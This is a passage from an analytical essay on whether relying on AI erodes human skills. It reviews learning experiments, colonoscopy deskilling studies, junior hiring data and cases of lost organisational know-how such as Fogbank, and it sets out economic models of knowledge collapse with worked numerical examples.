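Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran an experiment similar to the one with the engineers and got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a random half of the students use AI, and about 70% of that half did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations).

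Both experiments even used the same model, GPT-4o. One reason the results differed might be that Shen and Tamkin told their engineers to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, whereas the students earned more if they performed well. Most of the students who used AI did so to understand the topic. The few who had it write their essays handed in better ones that day, but had no such advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

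A trial with about a thousand high-school students shows how much the design of an AI tool matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues gave some of the students ordinary access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who practised without AI, these students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

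People who already have the skill may be better able to learn from a tool. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, similarly found that signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users of a practice site, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. These programmers chose for themselves whether to use AI, so talent or motivation could explain the difference.

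Institutions can also misjudge what their students or staff have learned. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from an online mathematics platform to compare problems that AI could easily solve with problems that it could not. After ChatGPT's release, students' later scores on the AI-solvable problems fell, relative to the others, on supervised tests. They rose on unsupervised tests, most likely because students used AI during the test. A school that looked only at unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were improving.

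Fan reviewed this literature and found effects on unaided ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive, and concluded that no existing study supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. That seems right, but the experiments do show that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it than they would have alone, especially if they only ask for the answer.

### After the tool is withdrawn

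Whether any of these losses is irreversible depends on what happens next. Psychologists have studied relearning since Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then memorised them again. He measured what had survived by the time he saved. If learning a list takes time T₁ at first and T₂ on the second occasion, the savings are

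s = (T₁ − T₂) / T₁

If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 15 minutes to relearn, the savings are 25%. Ebbinghaus still saved about a third of the time after a day and about a fifth after a month, although by then he could no longer recite the lists. Thomas Nelson showed in 1978 that people can relearn items faster even when they neither recall nor recognise them. Someone who fails a test may therefore still retain a good deal of knowledge. If a lapsed radiologist and a second-year trainee get the same score, the radiologist will probably improve faster.

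The results for physical skills are better still. In 1962, Fleishman and Parker reported that people who had learned a demanding tracking task on a simulator lost little of the skill in up to two years without practice, and soon regained what they had lost. But memorizing syllables and tracking with a joystick are not much like medical diagnosis, and the older research on skill decay suggests that physical skills last longer than other skills. It is reasonable to expect experienced professionals to relearn faster than they first learned, but those experiments can't show whether a radiologist would need a month or a year.

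The most relevant evidence on AI comes from Norway, where Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI program, then with it, and then without it again. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

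The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before they had the program and in 27.2% after it was gone. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. A lasting effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely for these six, though a smaller one is possible. The comparison is loose because the Polish team counted adenomas of any size. The Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the program than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

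The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the program and fell to 36.3% after they lost it. The last figure overstates their performance, because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. Adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), or almost no change. Patients in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, which may have affected the result. The last phase came on average about seventeen months after the first, and ordinary experience over that time could have hidden some damage from the program.

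Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once the program is removed. That would fit both studies, and it would make sense if reduced attention caused the decline, but nobody has observed such a recovery. To see one, researchers would have to test the same doctors without AI before they use the program, during the months when they use it on other days, and after it is removed. The Polish team made the first two measurements, and the Norwegian team made the first and last. None of the experiments with students or engineers measured recovery either. Barcaui, whose trial Fan describes, tested students 45 days later and found that those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points below those who had studied traditionally. That shows a gap can last for weeks, but the students had no chance to relearn before the test.

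Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, followed doctors for three years after a detection program was introduced. They also found no decline in how well the doctors performed procedures without it. Growing experience may have masked a loss here too.

Of the three studies that directly tested experienced professionals, one found a decline while they were using the tool and two found none. No study has found a decline that continued after the tool was gone. This is mildly reassuring about a few months or years of AI use, but it doesn't show what would happen to a radiologist who had only checked a system's output for ten years. The accountants had used their system for about that long, and they had forgotten real procedures.

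### Faded skills and skills never acquired

Relearning is faster only for people who learned the skill in the first place. Someone with savings s needs (1 − s)T to regain a skill that originally took time T. For someone who never learned it, s is zero and the full time is necessary. If a proportion v of a department once had the skill, the average retraining time is

T × (1 − v × s)

Suppose training takes 2,000 hours and lapsed veterans save 60% of that time (both numbers are invented). If 80% of the department are veterans, it needs an average of 1,040 hours per person. Once retirements have reduced that share to 20%, it needs 1,760 hours, even if the remaining veterans have forgotten nothing more. The formula underestimates the hours needed in the second case, because it assumes somebody can still teach the newcomers and because veterans save less time the longer they go without practice.

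A hospital's recovery plan could therefore work for years and then stop working without anyone noticing. A three-month refresher might be enough for doctors who used to read scans unaided, but it would do much less for doctors who had only ever worked with the system, because they would never have learned the skill it was meant to restore.

Training with AI doesn't have to produce people of the second kind. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in a classroom with active teaching. The designers made sure the students did the reasoning themselves. In endoscopy, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with a detection program went on to do better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective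 and covered only six doctors.

Larger trials have so far measured how doctors perform with AI assistance. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and less experienced doctors detect more adenomas while a program is helping them. According to the review, the priority question for future research is how they perform without it after training. Until this is known, a hospital that trains all its new doctors with the program can't know whether a refresher would be enough for them.

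## How professions and organisations lose know-how, and what rebuilding has cost

A refresher course needs a teacher who can do the work unaided. Professions produce such teachers largely as a side effect of ordinary work. Juniors do routine tasks under supervision, some become experts, and those experts supervise the next juniors. A law firm, for example, has trainees check contracts mainly because the contracts need checking, but the work also trains its future partners.

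If an AI system can check contracts more cheaply than trainees can, a law firm has less reason to hire trainees. Its partners still know what they knew and may get more done, so the firm may see no problem until they retire.

### A gap in hiring and the shortage that follows

A hypothetical profession admits 100 people a year. Each person takes ten years to become an expert, works as one for another 25 and then retires. Nobody leaves early. Employers then halve their intake for ten years before returning it to normal.

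| Years since the cut | Juniors | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 (normal hiring resumes) | 500 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The number of experts stays the same during the ten years of reduced hiring, because everyone who qualifies in that time entered before the cut. The shortage begins in year 10, when employers have resumed normal hiring and may think the problem is over. It lasts 35 years, because the gap closes only as the small cohorts retire and full ones replace them.

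More generally, let employers cut entry by a fraction c for D years, and let training take T years and an expert's career C years. If the cut is shorter than a career, the shortage begins T years after the cut, reaches a maximum of

c × D / C

of all experts, and ends T + C years after hiring returns to normal. Short training is a kind of protection. If it took two years instead of ten, the shortage would begin while employers were still hiring too few people, and they could respond.

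Employers could also catch up by hiring 150 people a year for the ten years after the cut, which would bring the profession back to 2,500 experts in year 30 instead of year 45. But in year 20, 2,000 experts would have 1,500 juniors to teach, or 0.75 each instead of the usual 0.4. Employers with more money could hire the extra juniors much more easily than they could get experts to give the extra attention.

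This assumes that people still need 2,500 experts. If AI systems have taken over a fifth of the experts' work by year 20, 2,000 are enough, and the shortage matters only if people have to take that work back.

### Juniors who learn from weaker experts

A profession's know-how can also decline while every junior still has a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. An expert's output depends on her own skill and on routine tasks that she leaves to novices or machines. A novice who works for her acquires exactly her skill.

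The knowledge that passes from an expert to a novice is tacit, so the novice can't get it from a manual. He also can't borrow money to pay for it, because a lender could neither check what he had learned nor repossess it. Instead, he gets it by accepting long hours or low pay to work for an expert.

Suppose each expert needs N tasks done and machines can do I of them. She then hires n = N − I novices, where n is more than 1. The model has as many novices as experts, so only the best 1/n of the experts hire anyone, and each of them passes her skill on to n people. In the long run, output grows from one period to the next by the factor

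n^θ

where θ is larger the further the best experts are ahead of the rest.

Now machines become able to do a further Δ tasks. The best experts need fewer novices, and those they no longer hire go to weaker experts who previously couldn't hire anyone at a profit. After t periods, output relative to what it would have been without the new machines is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

where m and h are the productivity of machines and of novices. The first factor is a gain because machines do the tasks better, and the second is a gain because more experts are at work. The third factor equals 1 at the start and then shrinks every period, as more novices learn from mediocre experts and later teach what they learned.

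Ide illustrates this with n = 1.7, Δ = 0.5, m = 2, h = 1 and θ = 0.5. Automation immediately raises output 68% above what it would otherwise have been. The gain shrinks to 41% after one period and 19% after two. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation, and it keeps falling further behind. The discount rate in the example suggests that a period is about ten years, so automation would look like a success for nearly three decades. The eventual loss occurs because the share of experts who teach rises from 59% to 83%.

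The best experts let this happen because they can't charge novices the full value of what they teach. Novices' pay can't fall below zero, so experts ignore part of that value when they decide whether to automate. Ide shows that this can leave the economy worse off overall if people give enough weight to the future.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of automation. If machines save experts so much supervision that they can run more projects at once, the best experts may end up with more novices. Technology that creates new tasks for juniors also speeds up growth, and automating a task that taught juniors nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this kind of expansion, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked which experts the displaced juniors later work for. As evidence that it matters whom juniors work for, Ide cites Oyer's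 finding that economists who look for their first job in a weak market start at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research.

Even in the bad case, expertise in the model keeps growing, though more slowly, as long as each expert needs more than one novice. If people later undid the automation, growth would return to its old rate but output would stay below its old path, much as it does after a banking crisis. That is a permanent loss in one sense, but hospitals would still have people who could read scans.

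### Whether employers are hiring fewer juniors

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation on data up to July 2025 gave 15%.

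Several details are consistent with training breaking down at the entry level. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines appear mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so AI has not caused a general loss of jobs.

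Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They note that exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and that the gap narrows when they control for how much education an occupation requires. They also report that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which overrepresents large firms.

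The economist David Deming suspects that remote work has reduced junior hiring. He told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. A New York Fed analysis, also reported by OPB, found that companies are less likely to hire new graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, partly with figures from Lambert and Schindler, and the gap persisted. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

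Other objections concern graduates as a whole. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America notes that recent graduates were already doing worse than other workers before the pandemic, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI as late as September 2023.

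These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop. She isn't counted as unemployed, but the profession has still lost a trainee. Hiring within each occupation matters more for the training chain than graduate unemployment does.

If a cohort of programmers is missing in 2026, the profession will have fewer experienced programmers in 2036, whether AI, remote work or interest rates kept them out. The cause mainly affects how long the gap will last. Interest rates go down again, but AI systems will probably keep improving, so a gap caused by AI could last longer.

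The gap so far would have little effect on the invented profession. An 11% cut in entry lasting four years would leave it with less than 2% fewer experts, and a 19% cut would leave it with 3% fewer. Employers don't report a collapse either. Just over a quarter of those surveyed by NACE, an American association of colleges and employers, said that AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. A gap that kept growing for another decade would be more worrying.

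### Fogbank

Organisations have lost know-how, and a few have paid to get it back. The best-known case is Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The US government made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped production and later dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, needed more. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the congressional auditors at the GAO.

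NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the pilot work temporarily lost its funding to other programmes. The agency also gave up on the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

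In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. A crash effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The trouble cost $69 million more than planned:

- $22 million went on fixing production.
- $23 million went on developing a substitute after all, which better computer models had by then made easier.
- $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby for a year, including the skills of technicians who had nothing to assemble.

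The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts a 2009 article from Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories. Staff had reconstructed the process from old records, but their Fogbank came out purer than the original, and the warheads needed the original level of impurity. Records can describe everything people did without showing which parts mattered, and the people themselves may not have known.

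NNSA disputes that it forgot anything. Its reply, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), blamed the normal difficulty of starting complex production from nothing, though it admitted that retirements had made this harder. The Center also thought that the auditors had found bad management rather than a lack of expertise. The timing gives this view some support, since the plant's late opening accounts for almost exactly the length of the delay. A better-run programme might have recovered the know-how in less than eight years. However, the $69 million overrun does not include the planned cost of the new plant.

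The rest of the nuclear weapons complex and private industry helped, and NNSA says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Better records might have prevented some of the trouble. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still relies on documents from Rocky Flats, a closed plant where teams recorded in detail how they made the plutonium cores of warheads.

The auditors also report that NNSA no longer made a plastic it needed for the B61 bomb, and that it spent an extra $11 million on an alternative it never managed to produce. The agency met its schedule without regaining the know-how because the military dropped a requirement, dismantled bombs yielded some of the old plastic, and the number of bombs to refurbish fell by about two-thirds.

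### Submarines and airliners

Britain had a more expensive experience with its Astute submarines. The Ministry of Defence signed the contract in 1997, eleven years after it had ordered the first submarine of the previous class, and many of the earlier designers had left. *Learning from Experience*, a RAND study for the ministry by Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, found that the ministry and the shipbuilder had both greatly underestimated the effect of the gap. The shipbuilder eventually brought in help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing nuclear submarines. A House of Commons committee later reported that the programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget.

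Lost know-how accounts for only part of that. The ministry had handed many of its responsibilities to the shipbuilder at the same time, and RAND found that both sides had also underestimated the effect of this change. Separating the effect of lost skills from that of other changes is a common difficulty, because an organisation that lets its skills lapse has often been cutting costs or reorganising in other ways.

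An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2012), which draws on RAND's work in Britain, the United States and Australia, concludes that skills in designing, building and testing submarines fade unless someone deliberately maintains them. It recommends writing down the lessons of each programme, good and bad, and using them in the next.

An organisation can lose know-how without stopping work. In a 2000 paper, the economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Aircraft normally take less labour to build as a factory gains experience, but the TriStar began to take more after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company was losing roughly 40% of its accumulated experience a year. Staff turnover and layoffs are likely reasons.

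At that rate, experience E changes from one year to the next as

E(next year) = 0.6 × E(this year) + aircraft built this year

A factory that loses 40% of its experience each year and builds 20 aircraft a year settles at an experience of 50 aircraft, because it then loses as much as it gains. If it cuts production to 5 a year, its experience falls towards 12.5. Suppose each doubling of experience reduces the labour per aircraft by 20%, a traditional rule of thumb in the industry. Experience has halved twice, so the labour per aircraft rises by about 56%. The low rate of production causes this increase, though managers might blame the workers.

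This kind of loss is expensive but reversible. Workers regain experience as production picks up again, provided the factory still has enough people who know the work to get it going. But an organisation that does only a token amount of a task may retain much less skill than its managers think.

Other losses are easy to repair. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in 1998, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill pointless. It resumed teaching it in 2015 because of worries that an enemy could interfere with the satellite system. The gap did little harm, because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill, which its students need for their licences. The basics also take hours to learn rather than years, which makes the skill much easier to rebuild than expertise in radiology or submarine design.

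### Local and simultaneous losses

The shipbuilder and the Naval Academy could turn to people elsewhere who had never stopped practising. Nobody else made Fogbank, so NNSA had to work out the process again, though it still had chemists, weapons physicists and a pilot plant. Recovery seems to need either surviving experts or people with closely related skills, and it goes faster with surviving experts.

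A handful of cases can't establish this firmly. They are also well known partly because somebody had a strong reason to recover the know-how and the money to do it. There are fewer reports of cases where recovery failed or nobody tried.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, from interviews with nuclear weapons designers, that designing the weapons depends on judgment that comes from years of practice and isn't in published physics. They concluded that if all the designers died without successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them would have to invent them again. As evidence, they pointed to the early Soviet and British programmes, which both needed years to build a bomb even though the Soviet Union had information from spies and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

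The same history shows that reinvention is possible. The United States built its first bomb in only a few years with no earlier experts to consult, though it spent enormous sums and employed many of the world's best physicists. A government that badly wanted to could presumably recover most lost skills this way. But for a hospital with patients waiting, the loss would still be irreversible in practice.

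If every organisation loses a skill at once, no one is left to teach it, so people have to reinvent it, which is slower and much less certain than being taught. How likely this is depends on whether organisations lose their skills independently. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 10% chance of losing the ability to read scans unaided. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten lose it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same system and keep or lose the skill together, the chance is 10%. Each hospital's own risk is the same in both cases, so none has a reason of its own to notice the difference.

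Even a worldwide loss of one skill might be manageable if related skills survived. If every country stopped training radiologists, there would still be surgeons, pathologists, textbooks and archives of old scans. Doctors could relearn much of the skill by comparing those scans with what surgeons later found, much as NNSA did with Fogbank. AI may make this harder than earlier machines did, because similar systems could take over radiology, pathology and general diagnosis in the same decades. The people who could have helped rebuild one specialty might then have lost their own skills too. This is the best reason to think that a simultaneous loss would differ in kind from a local one.

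AI could also make rebuilding easier, because a system that still reads scans well could help teach people to read them. People trying to recover lost crafts in the past had no such aid. Such teaching helps if a country simply changes its mind about relying on the system, but much less if it wants the skill back because the system has failed or people no longer trust it.

A simultaneous loss would at least be slow. If every employer in the world stopped hiring for the invented profession today, the number of experts would not fall for ten years. After thirty years, 500 experts would still be able to teach, but all of them would be within five years of retirement.

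## Models in which lost knowledge does not come back

The hypothetical profession that cut its hiring for ten years got its experts back after normal hiring resumed, though it took decades. Some economists and engineers have modelled a worse case, in which the less people know, the less reason they have to learn, so a loss of knowledge can lead to further loss.

Suppose a field's stock of knowledge loses 10% of its value each year as the world changes, and people add 10 units of new knowledge a year. The stock settles at 100 units. If a bad decade reduces it to 80, the field loses 8 units in the next year and adds 10, so the stock starts to recover. Now suppose people learn less when they have less to build on, and add S²/1,000 units a year when the stock is S. At 100 they still add 10. At 80 they lose 8 and add only 6.4, so the stock falls further, and the next year they add even less. The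 tipping point is 100, and below it the stock keeps falling unless somebody outside the field intervenes.

### Knowledge as a by-product

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model such a trap in detail in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a purely theoretical working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

The model separates general knowledge, which a whole community shares, from context-specific knowledge about a single case. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how a disease works and what symptoms the patient has. In the model, context-specific knowledge is useless to someone without general knowledge, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

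The effort people make to solve their own problems also adds to general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and learns something other engineers could use. She gets the full benefit of the repair but almost none of the benefit to others. Since nobody pays her for adding to general knowledge, she ignores the benefit to others when she decides how much effort to make.

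Then AI agents start giving good advice about each particular case. People sensibly make less effort, and each is better off for the moment. But in the basic model, general knowledge grows only through that effort, and it goes out of date as new diseases or financial products appear.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise the community's best estimate is. If N people pool what they learn, each makes an effort e, and a unit of effort yields c units of public knowledge, the next period's stock is given by

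1/X(next) = 1/(X + cNe) + d

where d measures how much the world changes between periods. Effort raises the stock from X to X + cNe, and change then erodes it. The stock can never exceed 1/d, however hard people work.

People choose their own effort, e. They gain more from studying a case when X is high, because general knowledge makes the details useful, and less when the AI is accurate, because they already have most of the details. Accurate advice therefore lowers effort, which lowers the stock of general knowledge, and the smaller stock lowers effort again in the next period.

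### When the decline becomes a trap

Whether this loop ends in collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to weaker incentives, which economists call the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the return to learning cuts effort by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Acemoglu and colleagues show that knowledge collapse becomes a self-reinforcing trap only if the elasticity is above 4.

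This number comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain a small stock with the effort people choose. When X is close to zero, the effort needed is proportional to X², so halving the stock cuts it to a quarter. The return to learning is proportional to √X, so halving the stock reduces the return to about 71%. With an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort to (1/√2)⁴, which is exactly a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, they cut it only to a half, which is more than needed, and the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

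The threshold of 4 depends on the model's assumptions, such as bell-curve errors and public knowledge that falls in proportion to effort. One extension allows public knowledge to fall more slowly than effort. If it falls with the square root of effort, the threshold rises to 8.

The table below applies the model to invented values, with an elasticity of 5, a maximum stock of 1, a cN of 40,000, and the other constants set to 1. An AI accuracy of 1 would match the precision of what people know about their own case before they study it.

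| AI accuracy | Tipping point | Healthy stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.009 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.49 |
| Above about 0.25 | None | None |

If the stock of knowledge starts above the tipping point, it moves to the healthy level and stays there, but if it starts below, it declines towards zero. The tipping point is unstable, since a community exactly on it would stay there only until the slightest disturbance. More accurate AI lowers the healthy level and raises the tipping point until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, every community's knowledge declines towards zero, however much it had at the start.

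As the AI's accuracy approaches 0.25, the healthy stock is still around 0.24, and then a tiny further improvement eliminates it. Someone who had watched the stock fall from 0.80 to 0.49 might reasonably expect the next improvement to reduce it by about as much as the last one did. The figure of 0.25 comes from invented values and is not a prediction about real systems, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the pattern holds generally when the elasticity is above 4.

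Pooling knowledge among more people raises the accuracy that a community can tolerate, but only slowly. In very large communities, doubling the tolerable accuracy requires roughly squaring the number of people, for example from a million to a trillion.

When the elasticity is below 4, accurate AI still erodes general knowledge, but any community with some knowledge left returns to its healthy level. MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary of the paper, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), cites professions with mandatory training as a case where people's learning is less sensitive to AI. Radiology would presumably qualify as long as its training still requires people to read scans.

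### Suspending the AI and then capping it

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase remedy. A regulator first suspends agentic AI, so that people have to learn for themselves, until the stock of knowledge is safely above the tipping point. The regulator then allows the AI back but permanently caps its accuracy, if necessary by adding random noise to its advice. The best cap is always below the accuracy at which the healthy level disappears. It can be zero, in which case the suspension is permanent.

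Suppose a community in the example uses AI with an accuracy of 0.2 and its stock has fallen to 0.05. That is below the tipping point of 0.079, so the stock will keep falling. Without AI the tipping point is 0.009, so the same stock starts to grow. Once it has grown a little, the regulator can allow AI with an accuracy of 0.1 without restarting the decline, because the tipping point at that accuracy is 0.025. With these invented values, though, people would do slightly better in the long run with no AI.

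Withdrawing the AI doesn't help if the stock has already fallen below 0.009, because the decline then continues even without AI. The loss is irreversible in this sense only below that level. Even if everybody in the example stopped learning completely, the stock would take about 110 periods to fall from 0.80 to 0.009. With less effective pooling (cN at 15,400), the margin is much smaller, and the community would pass the point of no return after about 11 periods. Each period is a new cohort of decision-makers, but the paper doesn't give its length in years.

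Rebuilding is also slow. From a stock of 0.1, the community needs seven periods without AI to get back above 0.5. Acemoglu and colleagues compare policies by their average welfare over an endless future, so the harm from any finite suspension, such as worse advice to patients during those seven periods, drops out of the calculation. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes the remedy as politically infeasible, and a health ministry does seem unlikely to make a diagnostic system less accurate on purpose.

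### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that the paper does not estimate the elasticity its result depends on. An elasticity above 4 seems high, because estimates of how working hours respond to pay are usually well below that. Learning may respond more strongly, though, and the figure could differ a lot between fields. For example, someone who needs a licence may have to study regardless of how good the AI is, while a hobbyist can stop.

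Their other main worry is that people may use the time AI saves to work on harder problems, which could add more to general knowledge than the work they gave up. The model leaves this out. If people did it systematically, its central mechanism would fail.

The best-known evidence for the mechanism is from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. This fall doesn't show that programmers know less. Kallel and El Louadi argue that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats or company wikis. The move would still matter if nobody else could read that reasoning, but it would matter less if AI companies used the chats to train systems that everyone can consult.

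The model also keeps the AI's accuracy constant while human knowledge disappears, even though Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems depend on human discoveries. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, lets that accuracy change. People in Le's model can ask an AI or make the effort to find out for themselves, and the AI learns from what they write. If it answers well, more people ask and fewer find out, so the AI has less new material to learn from and its answers get worse. Eventually finding out becomes worth the effort again. Le's model settles where asking and finding out are equally worthwhile, and some people always keep learning.

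This resembles Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about cultural evolution. Copying other people is easier than learning for oneself, so it spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody had copied, but the population doesn't collapse.

The two models differ mainly in how a decline affects people's incentive to learn. In Le's model, worse AI answers give people a reason to learn again, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the loss of general knowledge removes that reason because people can no longer use what they would learn about a case. Le's model seems more plausible while people can still recognise a bad answer. If nobody in a profession can, the AI could get worse without anyone deciding to study.

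### Older experts and synthetic data

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in Acemoglu and colleagues' model lives for one period and learns only for their own benefit. Real populations include older experts who teach or review other people's work because they care about their apprentices or their reputation. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help some anthropologists think explains the long human lifespan. AI advice about individual cases doesn't weaken these motives, so such experts would keep adding to public knowledge after newcomers stopped, and the stock of that knowledge could no longer settle at zero.

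Acemoglu and colleagues had already added something mathematically similar. In one extension, AI systems generate synthetic data, meaning new knowledge that doesn't depend on human effort. This is most realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games or formal proofs. If the systems add u units in each period, the equation becomes

1/X(next) = 1/(X + cNe + u) + d

and the lowest possible resting point is above zero.

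The inflow can be small because a small stock needs little upkeep. In the invented example, the healthy community produces about 3.3 units of public knowledge per period. An inflow of 0.01, or 0.3% of that, would keep the stock at 0.095 or higher even if everyone else stopped learning. That is only about 12% of the healthy level, but it is more than ten times the tipping point without AI, so suspending the AI would still let the stock recover. In this example, a handful of committed experts could therefore make the collapse reversible, though they couldn't prevent the decline. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the lowest resting point falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

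Le measured a comparable effect in simple word-prediction models that learned repeatedly from their own output. After twelve rounds, the models kept about a fifth of the rare words in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They kept about half when a tenth of the text in each round was real.

Robbins's experts provide a permanent inflow only if new experts replace them. If a profession stops training newcomers, its last experts retire after one career and the inflow ends. Synthetic data doesn't depend on new experts, but it doesn't preserve human capacity either. People who can look up correct proofs or diagnoses in an archive may still be unable to do the work or judge whether a new result is right.

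### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues model the skill itself. H is people's ability to do a task, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that they delegate to AI. Their equations are

dH/dt = a(H + r)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate a, but only from the share of the work they still do. They learn faster if they already have some skill. The small term r, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. They forget at a rate b, in proportion to how much they delegate.

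In the second equation, K is the AI's ability. People delegate more if the AI is better than they are (γ measures how quickly they respond) and if other people delegate (δ measures this social pressure). When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. Either people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no skill left.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness and an AI that was unavailable 5% of the time. When the AI's ability was below 0.80, people's average ability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the critical threshold near 0.85, where people's ability drops most steeply. They estimated the ability of real AI systems by dividing their scores on four tests by human scores, which put GPT-4 at 0.86 in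 March 2023. If these figures could be taken at face value, AI would have passed the threshold by then.

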